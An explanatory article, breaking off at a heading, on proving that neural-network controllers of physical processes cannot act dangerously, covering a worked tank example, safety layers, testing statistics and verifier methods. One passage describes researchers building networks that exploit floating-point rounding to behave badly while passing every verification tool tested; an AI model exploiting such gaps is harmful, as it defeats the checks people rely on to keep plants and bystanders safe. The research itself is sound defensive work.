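# Proving that AI controllers of physical processes cannot act dangerously, and safeguarding the machines in hardware

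## How an AI system controls a physical process, and what makes an action dangerous

Automatic control is the branch of engineering that keeps physical processes where people want them, such as a liquid at a set level or a motor at a set speed. A device repeatedly reads sensors, works out a command and sends it to a valve, motor or heater. In most factories, engineers still hand-write the rule that turns readings into commands. A small number of plants now use an AI system that learns the rule through training, and the learned rule may consist of thousands or even billions of numbers that no engineer chose. A mistake in the rule can spill acid or crush a hand. Engineers can guard against this by proving mathematically that the AI cannot issue a dangerous command. When nobody can supply a proof, simple software and hardware around the AI can limit the harm.

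Engineers use a few terms more strictly than people do in everyday speech. The *plant* is the physical process or machine being controlled, such as a refinery or a drone. The *controller* is whatever turns sensor readings into commands, and the *actuator*, such as a valve or a motor, acts on the plant. The sensor, controller, actuator and plant form a *control loop*, a cycle that repeats for as long as the machine runs.

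### Once round the control loop

A tank of liquid is a process simple enough to check by hand. The tank in this example overflows when the level rises above 2.00 m, and the target level is 1.5 m. Every 10 seconds, the controller reads the level, x, and commands a change in level, u, over the next 10 seconds. The valves allow changes from -0.05 m (draining) to +0.10 m (filling). If the valves carry out the command perfectly, the next level is x + u.

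The cycle starts with a sample, a single reading of the sensors. Until the next sample, the controller receives no new information and its last command stays in force, so the sampling interval has to suit how quickly the plant can become dangerous. Ten seconds is short enough for the tank, whose level can rise by at most 10 cm in that time. An impact wrench, a power tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second, needs far more frequent sampling. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, used an interval of one millisecond.

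Next the controller computes its command. The plant keeps changing during the computation, so a late command fits an earlier state of the plant. The actuator adds its own delay, because a valve takes time to move and a motor takes time to gain speed. The plant's response then depends on the command, the plant's physics and disturbances such as a surge in the supply pipe. The next sample records the result.

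In symbols, the new state depends on the old state and the command, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the command depends on the target r and the measurement y, u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t)). *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, uses essentially this notation. The measurement y is written separately from the true state x because the two can differ. A sensor may be noisy, stuck or missing. The wrench, for example, has no direct measurement of its hammer's speed, so its controller works from an estimate.

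Fink and colleagues also distinguish functional requirements from safety requirements, which people easily confuse. A functional requirement describes what the system is for, such as getting a temperature to settle around 30°C. A safety requirement describes what must never happen, such as the temperature exceeding 60°C. For the tank, the functional requirement is to hold the level at 1.5 m, and the safety requirement is to keep it at or below 2.00 m. A controller can do badly at its functional requirement and still satisfy its safety requirement, and most of the proofs engineers attempt concern only safety requirements.

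### A neural network small enough to read

The tank's controller is a neural network, a formula that chains together many small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the *weights*, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bent function. The commonest such function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. Training means adjusting the weights and constants until the network's outputs suit its makers. The tank's network has two neurons:

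u = -0.05 + ReLU(0.8 - 0.5x) - ReLU(0.65 - 0.5x)

The weight on the level x is -0.5 in both neurons. Working through a few levels shows what the formula does.

| Level x (m) | First neuron | Second neuron | Command u (m) | Next level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.40 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.05 | 1.45 |
| 1.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | -0.05 | 1.75 |

Below 1.3 m both neurons are active, their slopes cancel, and the tank fills at the maximum rate. Between 1.3 m and 1.6 m only the first neuron is active, and the command falls as 0.75 - 0.5x, reaching zero at the 1.5 m target. Above 1.6 m both neurons output zero, which leaves only the constant -0.05, so the tank drains. Starting from 1.00 m, the level rises to 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.40 and then 1.45 m, and each later step halves the remaining gap to the target.

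This rule is an ordinary proportional controller written in another notation. Its output is half the distance to the target, restricted to the range the valves allow.

### Kinds of AI controller

The tank's network therefore belongs to a family of small networks that reproduce a conventional controller. The most common conventional design is the PID controller, which combines the present error with its accumulated past and its rate of change. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) shows how to write a PID controller exactly as a tiny network. On eight simulated plants, including two coupled tanks, the commands and outputs of the two versions agreed to within 2 × 10⁻¹³. Such a network is exactly as safe as the controller it reproduces, but safety can't be inferred this way when a network only approximates a controller or wasn't copied from one.

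The usual reason to accept an approximate copy is speed. At every step, a *model predictive controller* simulates the plant some way ahead, searches for the best series of commands that respects the limits, and applies the first command. For the impact wrench, Benazet and colleagues found that this search took 116 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, but the tool allows only one millisecond. They therefore solved 1.5 million cases in advance and trained a network with five layers of fifty neurons to reproduce the answers. The network took 0.24 milliseconds. For the same reason, *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems* (Hovaldt Højrup, 2026) copied a predictive controller for ventilation at CERN, which cut the computing time by a factor of about 460 in simulation.

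In 35,000 simulated runs of the wrench, the network stayed within 2% of the original controller throughout 97.99% of the runs and strayed further in about 700. The team, working with the tool maker Hilti, then ran the network on a real wrench on a test bench. It tracked the desired spring angle at impact much better than the older speed controller had, though it settled near 0.16 radians when the target was 0.2. Neither controller broke the limit on the hammer's travel, but the resistance was moderate, so the trial is weak evidence of how the network behaves close to that limit. Bench tests like this are still among the more advanced work in the field. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by several control-research groups, reports "only a few applications in hardware" for networks that imitate predictive controllers, among them power electronics,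 robots and production-grade control units for cars.

In *reinforcement learning*, the AI has no example to copy. It tries out commands, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually shifts towards commands that bring higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing commands is called its *policy*. Designers can include a penalty for unsafe behaviour in the reward, but this only discourages the behaviour and does not rule it out. In the tutorial's table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of basic reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

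The best-documented plant under such a policy is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials in Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the AI, announced that the policy had controlled the column for 35 days without a break in early 2022 and then for most of a year, with 40% less steam than under manual control. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the policy has been in routine production for more than four years. The engineers first trained it on a simulator they had built from plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. ENEOS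 kept conventional controllers wherever they already worked well and gave the AI a job that still needed constant human attention.

The newest controllers are large models with up to billions of weights. In robotics, vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to Schoellig and colleagues, these models are trained mainly by imitating demonstrations, often combined with reinforcement learning. In process plants, a large model would more naturally issue *set-points*, the target values that conventional controllers then pursue. Jingbo Petrochemical uses TPT, the Chinese automation firm SUPCON's large model for time-series data. PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) presents TPT as helping the company move towards AI-driven autonomous operation. That description leaves open whether TPT advises an operator or writes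 set-points into the control system itself. The numbers may be identical either way, but in the second case no person checks for a bad one before the controllers act on it.

How a neural network can be checked depends on its size. A person can check two neurons by hand, but checking the wrench's 250 neurons requires software, and a model with billions of weights is far larger still.

### The layers around the controller

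Process engineers protect a plant with layers of safeguards, because relying on the controller alone would be unwise. Each layer deals with whatever the previous one failed to stop.

The AI usually handles normal control, the innermost layer, which in the tank means holding the level near 1.5 m. If the level climbs well above that, an alarm calls an operator, who can close the inlet by hand. Alarms are cheap and flexible, but they depend on someone noticing in time and understanding what has gone wrong. The next layer acts without people. A separate level switch, wired to a separate valve, cuts off the inflow when the liquid reaches a fixed height. This automatic shutdown is called a *trip*. A related device, the *interlock*, physically prevents an action unless some condition holds, for instance by keeping the inlet shut while the drain is under repair. The outermost layer is mechanical,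 such as an overflow pipe or a wall around the tank. It needs no electricity or software and works however the controller behaves.

The ENEOS column follows this pattern. Fixed rules limit what the policy may command, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at the company, told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Some designs add a *runtime checker*, a simple component that inspects each AI command before it reaches the actuator and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

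The Purdue model is a different classification that often appears in the same discussions and can cause confusion. It sorts a plant's equipment by distance from the physical process, from sensors and valves at level 0, through local controllers and supervisory systems, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. A computer's level does not show what would stop an accident, but the model is still useful for describing where AI is used. In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, place predictive machine learning typically at levels 0 to 3 and large language models typically at levels 4 and 5. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

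### What makes an action dangerous

Suppose the tank holds a caustic liquid. The liquid is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm, even when all the equipment works. Now the level sensor jams at 1.20 m while the true level is 1.50 m. The jammed part is a *fault*, a defect in a component. It causes a *failure*, the event in which the sensor stops measuring the level correctly. The network receives the reading 1.20 m and commands +0.10 m, which would be correct if the level were 1.20 m. It repeats this command every 10 seconds. The first five commands raise the true level to 2.00 m, and the sixth raises it to 2.10 m. A *safety specification* states exactly which states or actions are forbidden, and here it is x ≤ 2.00. At 2.10 m the tank is in an *unsafe state*, one that the specification forbids.

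The network made no calculation errors in that minute, so a search for defects in it would have found none, but the tank still overflowed. Faults can also be harmless. If the sensor had jammed at 1.80 m, the network would have drained the tank, which would disrupt production but not break the rule against overflow. (If running dry would wreck a pump, the specification needs a second rule to forbid it.) A proof should therefore address commands and their consequences, whether or not any part is faulty.

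A *dangerous action* is a command that, in the plant's present state, can lead to an unsafe state that no later command can prevent. With perfect valves, a command to the tank is dangerous exactly when x + u is greater than 2.00 m. Raising the level by 0.10 m is harmless at 1.20 m but causes a spill at 1.95 m, because the level would reach 2.05 m. A fixed list of forbidden commands therefore cannot separate safe commands from dangerous ones. Any rise from 2.00 m causes an overflow, so a limit on u that was safe at every level would have to forbid filling the tank.

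Robots present the same difficulty in a messier form. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to carry a workpiece while a person reached into the shared workspace in various ways. A sweep of the arm that is routine in an empty workspace can injure someone whose hand is in the path. The person's position is therefore part of the state, and the controller has to sense it or assume the worst case.

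In the definition, "can lead" includes outcomes that occur only with an unlucky disturbance. Filling by 0.10 m at 1.90 m brings a perfect tank exactly to the brim, but if the valve can err by a millimetre, the same command is dangerous. "No later command can prevent" refers to every command the actuators can carry out, whether or not the controller would choose it. By this definition, the first four commands in the jammed-sensor example were not dangerous, because draining would still have saved the tank. The network would not have drained it, however, because the sensor read 1.20 m. Whether a controller will actually choose a command that prevents the danger depends on how the whole loop behaves over time, and cannot be determined from a single command.

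Commands that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in sequence. Letting gas into a furnace is normal, and so is striking a spark, but striking the spark several minutes after letting in the gas can cause an explosion. The definition covers this case if the state includes the unburnt gas in the chamber. Striking the spark is then a dangerous action in that state, but letting in the gas was not, because someone could still have flushed the chamber with air.

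Delay causes the same problem in the tank. Suppose the valves respond one full period late. The level is 1.85 m, nothing is pending, and a badly designed controller commands +0.10 m. Ten seconds later the level is still 1.85 m, and the controller commands +0.10 m again. This second command passes a check of the level alone, because 1.85 + 0.10 is only 1.95. But the first command has yet to take effect, so the level rises to 1.95 m and then 2.05 m, and no later command can act in time to prevent it. The correct test includes the pending change, 1.85 + 0.10 + 0.10, and rejects the second command. The "present state" therefore has to include everything already in motion, which for real machinery means half-closed valves, the momentum of moving parts and heat stored in metal. A proof that leaves one of these out can be valid and still not apply to the real plant.

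Stopping is the other hard case, because refusing a doubtful command does not keep every machine safe. It does work for the tank, where with u = 0 and perfect valves, a level that is safe now is safe in 10 seconds. For a drone, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced the conventional chain of controllers in PX4, an open-source autopilot, with a network that sets the motor speeds directly. PX4's documentation, *Neural Network Control*, still marks such modules as experimental. If a checker blocked a suspicious command from the network by cutting the motors, the drone would fall. Chemical reactors that generate their own heat have a similar problem, because the reaction continues after the cooling pump stops.

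The definition needs no exception for these plants, because "stop" is a command like any other and has to pass the same test in the same state. A drone high up may recover from a brief loss of power, but one a few metres above a crowd cannot. Sometimes no command passes the test. If a drone is far out over water without enough charge to get back, it will be lost whatever the controller does, and the dangerous action was the earlier command that took it too far out to return. The safe response for plants of this kind, such as a landing or a slow cool-down, also has to be controlled, so a trustworthy controller must be ready to carry it out while there is still time.

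## What a safety proof claims, and why testing alone cannot replace it

The tank's controller gives 8,640 commands a day, and whether each one is dangerous depends on the level at the time. Nobody can list those levels in advance, so a useful proof has to cover ranges of situations. Researchers typically claim that the controller and the plant model together satisfy the safety specification for every starting state in a given set, every disturbance within a given bound and every step up to a given horizon.

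### The claim, piece by piece

For the tank, let d be the amount by which each step's change in level differs from the command, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(x(t)) + d(t). One possible claim is then:

*For every starting level x(0) from 1.00 m to 1.60 m, every sequence of disturbances d between -0.02 m and +0.02 m, and every step t from 0 to 30, x(t) ≤ 2.00 m.*

The claim is true, and checking the worst case proves it. Under the network's rule, a higher current level never produces a lower next level than a lower current level would, so the worst case is the highest starting level with the largest upward disturbance at every step. In that case the level falls from 1.60 m to 1.57 m, then to 1.555 m, and settles towards 1.54 m. From lower starting levels, it approaches 1.54 m without passing it.

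*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a general version. It specifies a set of initial states, a set of permitted perturbations, a number of time steps and the unsafe states at each step, and requires that no trajectory enters an unsafe state. Its definition of a safe system also requires every trajectory to reach a goal, which for the tank would be a functional requirement.

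The starting set is easy to overlook. If an operator switches the controller on at 1.95 m, which is outside that set, the claim doesn't apply. The tank is safe from there too, but that needs a separate proof.

The disturbance covers everything that makes the real level differ from the prediction, such as an inaccurate valve or a surge in the supply. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also represents wind gusts and unmodeled friction as a disturbance, and assumes it always takes the worst permitted value. With this assumption, engineers don't need to estimate how likely a surge is, but they must be sure of its maximum size.

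If surges can in fact add 0.06 m per step, the drain can't keep up, because it removes only 0.05 m. From 1.60 m, a sustained surge raises the level by 1 cm every 10 seconds. After 30 steps the level is 1.90 m, so a five-minute claim is true even with this larger bound. But a proof with a horizon gives no assurance about later steps, and here the tank overflows at the 41st step, just under seven minutes in.

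The plant model is an assumption too. The equation above gives the network the true level, so the proof does not cover a jammed sensor. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in a small autonomous racing car, whose network steered by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The team set out to prove that, from a 20 cm-wide range of starting positions, the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls of a hallway for 7 seconds. They then tested the verified controllers in a real hallway. With all the reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of the runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often because reflected beams gave false distances, and the proofs applied only to a hallway without reflections.

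The controller in a proof is also a model. Proofs usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, a standard number format, 2⁵³ + 1 - 2⁵³ can come to 0, while 2⁵³ - 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular computers. The networks fooled every verification tool the researchers tested. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary rounding would do no harm in the tank, where the level stays 40 cm below the brim. The finding is more worrying for a controller from an untrusted supplier.

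### Kinds of guarantee

Some proofs concern the network alone and others the whole loop. A claim about the network alone relates its inputs to its outputs. For example, the tank's network commands -0.05 m for every reading of 1.60 m or more. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020), a survey of both kinds, explains that a claim about the whole loop concerns the plant's states over time. Claims about the network alone are easier to prove because they need no plant model. But draining above 1.60 m prevents an overflow only if the drain outpaces the inflow, which depends on the pipes.

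A claim about the loop can cover a fixed period or unlimited time. Mitsch observes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that fixed-period proofs in practice reach "at most seconds", because the methods overestimate what the plant might do. Such proofs establish little about a flight of several hours. Proofs for unlimited time avoid the cut-off but are harder to find. For the tank with 0.06 m surges, no such proof exists, because the tank eventually overflows.

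A proof method is *sound* if every claim it accepts is true, provided its assumptions hold, and *complete* if it accepts every true claim. One crude method puts limits on the tank controller's two neurons separately, ignoring the fact that both receive the same reading. For levels between 1.00 m and 1.60 m, it gives a maximum command of +0.25 m, when the real maximum is +0.10 m. This error is on the cautious side, so the method is sound, but it is incomplete because it may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. Ordinary testing searches for a failure and declares the system safe if it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that a method of this kind is complete but not sound.

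Finally, a guarantee can be absolute, covering every disturbance within the bound, or probabilistic, giving a minimum probability of staying safe. A probabilistic guarantee requires knowing how likely the disturbances are. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surge above 0.02 m, independently of the other steps. The chance of 30 steps without such a surge is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%, so the tank stays safe for five minutes with at least that probability. For a whole day, the same argument guarantees only about 0.02%, because at least one such surge is almost certain, even if most would do no harm. A probability of staying safe therefore means little without a stated period. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines the problem with both a probability threshold and a time horizon, which may be infinite.

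Other probabilistic guarantees are based on sampled runs. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses the errors in a sample of runs to bound the errors in new runs of the same kind. If conditions change, the bound may no longer hold.

### From a hazard to a formula

Someone has to write a specification before anyone can prove that a controller meets it. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow, drawn from recent standards, that divides this job among three people. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks and states what must not happen. A control engineer turns this into limits on quantities in the plant. An expert in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for checking designs, then writes the limits as formulas that a verification tool can accept. Because the three come from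 different disciplines, they easily misunderstand one another and often have to repeat the process several times.

A temperature limit of 60°C is easy to write as a formula, T(t) ≤ 60 for every t. The overflow rule, x(t) ≤ 2.00, is just as simple, but it covers only the moments when the controller takes a sample, so the control engineer has to decide whether that is enough. It is enough for a tank that fills steadily, but a robot arm could swing through a forbidden area between two samples.

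*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The hazard is an overdose, and the control requirement is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe. The paper's first formula is true if *some* list of doses keeps the patient below the limit. Giving no drug at all would satisfy that, so the second version refers to the doses the controller itself chooses.

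They then found a condition on a single dose that guarantees the whole claim. The present concentration, plus the most that the new dose can add, must not exceed C_safe. If each dose has peaked before the next one, a network that always meets this condition keeps the patient within the limit indefinitely. An automatic tool checked the condition on the network alone. The team then used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the condition implies the claim about the patient. The result depends on a model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume. It also covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave vancomycin would pass.

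"Do not hurt a bystander" has no comparable formula. The control engineer would have to define a bystander by what the sensors can measure, set limits on what that person might do next, and decide how much force counts as hurting, which differs between a shoulder and an eye. In practice, engineers prove a measurable substitute. Ivanov and colleagues replaced "do not crash" with a distance of 0.3 m from the walls, and a robot's makers might require the arm to stop whenever the sensors detect someone within a metre. A proof of that rule would not cover a workpiece that flies out of the gripper, or a person the camera fails to recognise. The wider the range of things an AI can do, the harder it is to find a good substitute, and people disagree about whether anyone could trust a plant model for an open-ended AI.

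### Proofs, tests and certificates

A proof covers every situation in its claim, but only as the model represents it. A test runs the real controller, preferably on the real plant, but covers only the situations that occur during the test. Because it used the real system, a hallway test revealed the racing car's reflections. Simulation is testing on a model of the plant. It costs little and endangers nobody, but it shares the model's errors and still covers only a sample of situations. A *statistical bound* uses passed tests to estimate the highest plausible failure rate under similar conditions. *Certification* is an authorised body's decision that the evidence meets a standard. That evidence may include all of these, along with records of how the developers worked, so a certificate does not imply that anyone has proved the controller safe.

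### How long a test has to run

Suppose a controller has dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without one is e^(-λn). After a test with no dangerous failures, statisticians reject any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Solving e^(-λn) = 0.05 gives a limit of λ = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. A thousand hours without a dangerous failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 per thousand hours.

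A confidence of 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). People often misread it as a 95% probability that the controller is good enough.

To show that a controller fails less than once in ten million hours, testers would have to run it for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. Running a hundred identical tanks side by side would shorten this to 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the tests count only if they use the same version of the software. Testing would therefore have to start over if the network were retrained.

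In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, the first failure would occur after 1.1 million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

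One apparent shortcut is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But different programmers can make the same mistake. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable versions, confirming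 independence would take as long as testing the complete system.

No experiment could show that formal verification produces ultra-reliable software either, so Butler and Finelli thought the choice of method had to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest grade of software, even though it recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

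### Faster and better-aimed tests

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. The tank is one of these. Thirty million hours contain 10.8 billion ten-second steps, and a computer that simulates a million steps a second would finish in three hours. Butler and Finelli expected few real systems to benefit, partly because slow systems usually need more computing for each input, and partly because someone has to check every answer.

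Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether a run counts as a failure. If the simulator in the tank's three-hour test doesn't model jammed sensors, for example, billions of clean steps give no evidence of how the controller handles them.

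Random simulation also spends most of its time on uneventful runs. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes how the data needed often grows dramatically as dangerous events become rarer. *Importance sampling* makes rare events common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If a large surge really happens once in a million steps and the simulator produces one every hundred, each simulated surge counts as one ten-thousandth of a surge. The resulting estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-a-million figure, and it leaves out any danger that nobody put into the simulator. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that methods like this typically need validated simulation models, detailed failure data or complete prior assumptions about the failure rate.

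Detailed failure data can be hard to get. A monitor that can override a self-driving car may fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not which way. Salako and Muhammad found that using such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Another response is to take into account what engineers knew before the test. Zhao and colleagues ask assessors for a limited statement of prior confidence and then calculate the most pessimistic result compatible with it. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is below one per 100 million hours, their formula requires about 8.3 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in a rate below one per ten million hours. The classical rule requires 30 million. The smaller figure is still about 950 years, and the saving depends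 entirely on the original 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, in which case the statistical argument already relies partly on proof.

The limits of these methods depend on the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject a single limit for all software, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control is a vast network of programs. They also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Without such records, engineers cannot convert a proof into a failure rate that they can compare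 directly with test results.

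## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove things about it. The usual claim is that every input in a *box*, which sets a lowest and highest value for each input, produces an output in an allowed set.

For the tank, the box contains all levels from 0 m to 2 m, and the allowed outputs are the commands that the valves can carry out, from -0.05 m to +0.10 m. If the network's output fell outside this range, the next level would no longer be x + u, so any argument about the whole loop depends on the claim that the output stays within it. Testing individual levels cannot prove this claim, because there are infinitely many. A *verifier*, a program that proves or refutes such claims, must cover all the levels at once.

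### Bounding the output layer by layer

The crude method mentioned earlier, which limits each neuron separately, works through the network one layer at a time. The tank's first neuron computes ReLU(0.8 - 0.5x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the sum inside falls from 0.8 to -0.2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.8. The second neuron computes ReLU(0.65 - 0.5x), whose output lies between 0 and 0.65. The command is -0.05 plus the first output minus the second:

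- highest: -0.05 + 0.8 - 0 = 0.75
- lowest: -0.05 + 0 - 0.65 = -0.70

These *interval bounds* are correct but far too wide to prove the claim. The figure of 0.75 combines the first neuron's output for an empty tank with the second neuron's output for a full one, but a tank cannot be empty and full at the same time. In a deep network, the same error recurs at every layer and grows.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the level, x, by bounding its output between two straight lines. On this box, the first neuron's output is never more than 0.8 - 0.4x. The second neuron's output is never less than 0.52 - 0.4x, which is 0.8 times the sum inside it. The command is therefore at most -0.05 + (0.8 - 0.4x) - (0.52 - 0.4x) = 0.23. The level cancels out, so this limit holds throughout the box. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of -0.18.

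The factor of 0.8 in the second line could be any number from 0 to 1 and the bound would still be valid, but a factor of 1 gives a looser limit of 0.30. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes such factors automatically with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. Other verifiers pass slanted shapes called zonotopes from layer to layer, which also preserve some of the links between neurons. All these methods are sound but incomplete.

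### Splitting into cases

The bounds are loose because each neuron is active for some levels in the box and inactive for others. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula whose exact range is easy to calculate. Two neurons allow four patterns. Three of them match the three parts of the tank's rule, in which the command is 0.10 up to 1.3 m, falls to -0.05 by 1.6 m, and stays there. The fourth pattern, with only the second neuron active, never occurs because the second neuron switches off first as the level rises.

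The true range is therefore -0.05 to 0.10, which proves the claim.

Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one, since 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Branch and bound* splits the problem only where necessary. It first computes bounds for the whole box with a fast method. If these don't prove the claim, it divides the problem in two, either by fixing whether one neuron is active or by splitting the range of an input. It then bounds each part and keeps splitting those it hasn't proved. Most verifiers also search for a *counterexample*, an input in the box whose output is not allowed, because finding one disproves the claim and the verifier can stop.

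For the tank, the straight-line bounds fail on the whole box because their upper bound on the command is 0.23, above the allowed 0.10. Cutting the box at 1 m is enough to prove the lower half safe, since both neurons are always active there and the command is exactly 0.10. The upper half still has an upper bound of 0.16, so it needs another cut at 1.5 m. The bounds are then 0 to 0.10 for levels from 1 m to 1.5 m and -0.05 to 0 above that, which completes the proof with three pieces.

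The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, searched for counterexamples and then computed straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 claims, compared with 1,982. The two programs differ in other ways, but the gap is much larger for proofs, where splitting should matter most.

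### Handing the problem to a solver

Another approach is to describe the network as a list of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. For the tank's upper limit, the solver looks for an x from 0 to 2 that makes u greater than 0.10. If it shows that no such x exists, the claim is proved.

The difficulty is the bend in each ReLU. Let z be the sum inside the first neuron and y its output. Then either z is at least 0 and y = z, or z is negative and y = 0. An *SMT solver*, which combines logic with arithmetic, accepts this either-or statement directly. A *mixed-integer* solver, of the kind that companies use for scheduling, needs a switch s that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

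y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 0.8s,  y ≤ z + 0.2(1 - s)

When s is 1, y must equal z, and when s is 0, y must be 0. The constants 0.8 and 0.2 come from the interval bounds on the neuron, so even crude bounds are useful to a solver, and tighter bounds shorten its search.

This method always reaches an answer eventually, but it can take a very long time. Fink and colleagues explain that solvers alone face too many combinations to check, while bounds alone become too loose in deep networks. The best verifiers combine the two with branch and bound, and have proved properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs.

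### Why no known method is always fast

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right hint. Here the hint is a list of which neurons are active. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly find out whether it has a counterexample with that pattern of active neurons.

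"Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. It is enough to translate 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment meets them all. To turn a puzzle into a network, let each input run from 0 (no) to 1 (yes) and build two kinds of parts:

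- For the condition "A or B or not C", add the neuron ReLU(c - a - b). It outputs 1 if the condition fails, which happens only when A and B are no and C is yes. For every other assignment it outputs 0.
- For each variable, add ReLU(a) - ReLU(2a - 1). This is zero when a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it exposes any input that is not a clear yes or no.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, for any NP-complete problem.

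This result concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles of up to 100 variables, with one neuron for each condition and two for each variable. Four verifiers solved all of them.

### ACAS Xu, the first standard test

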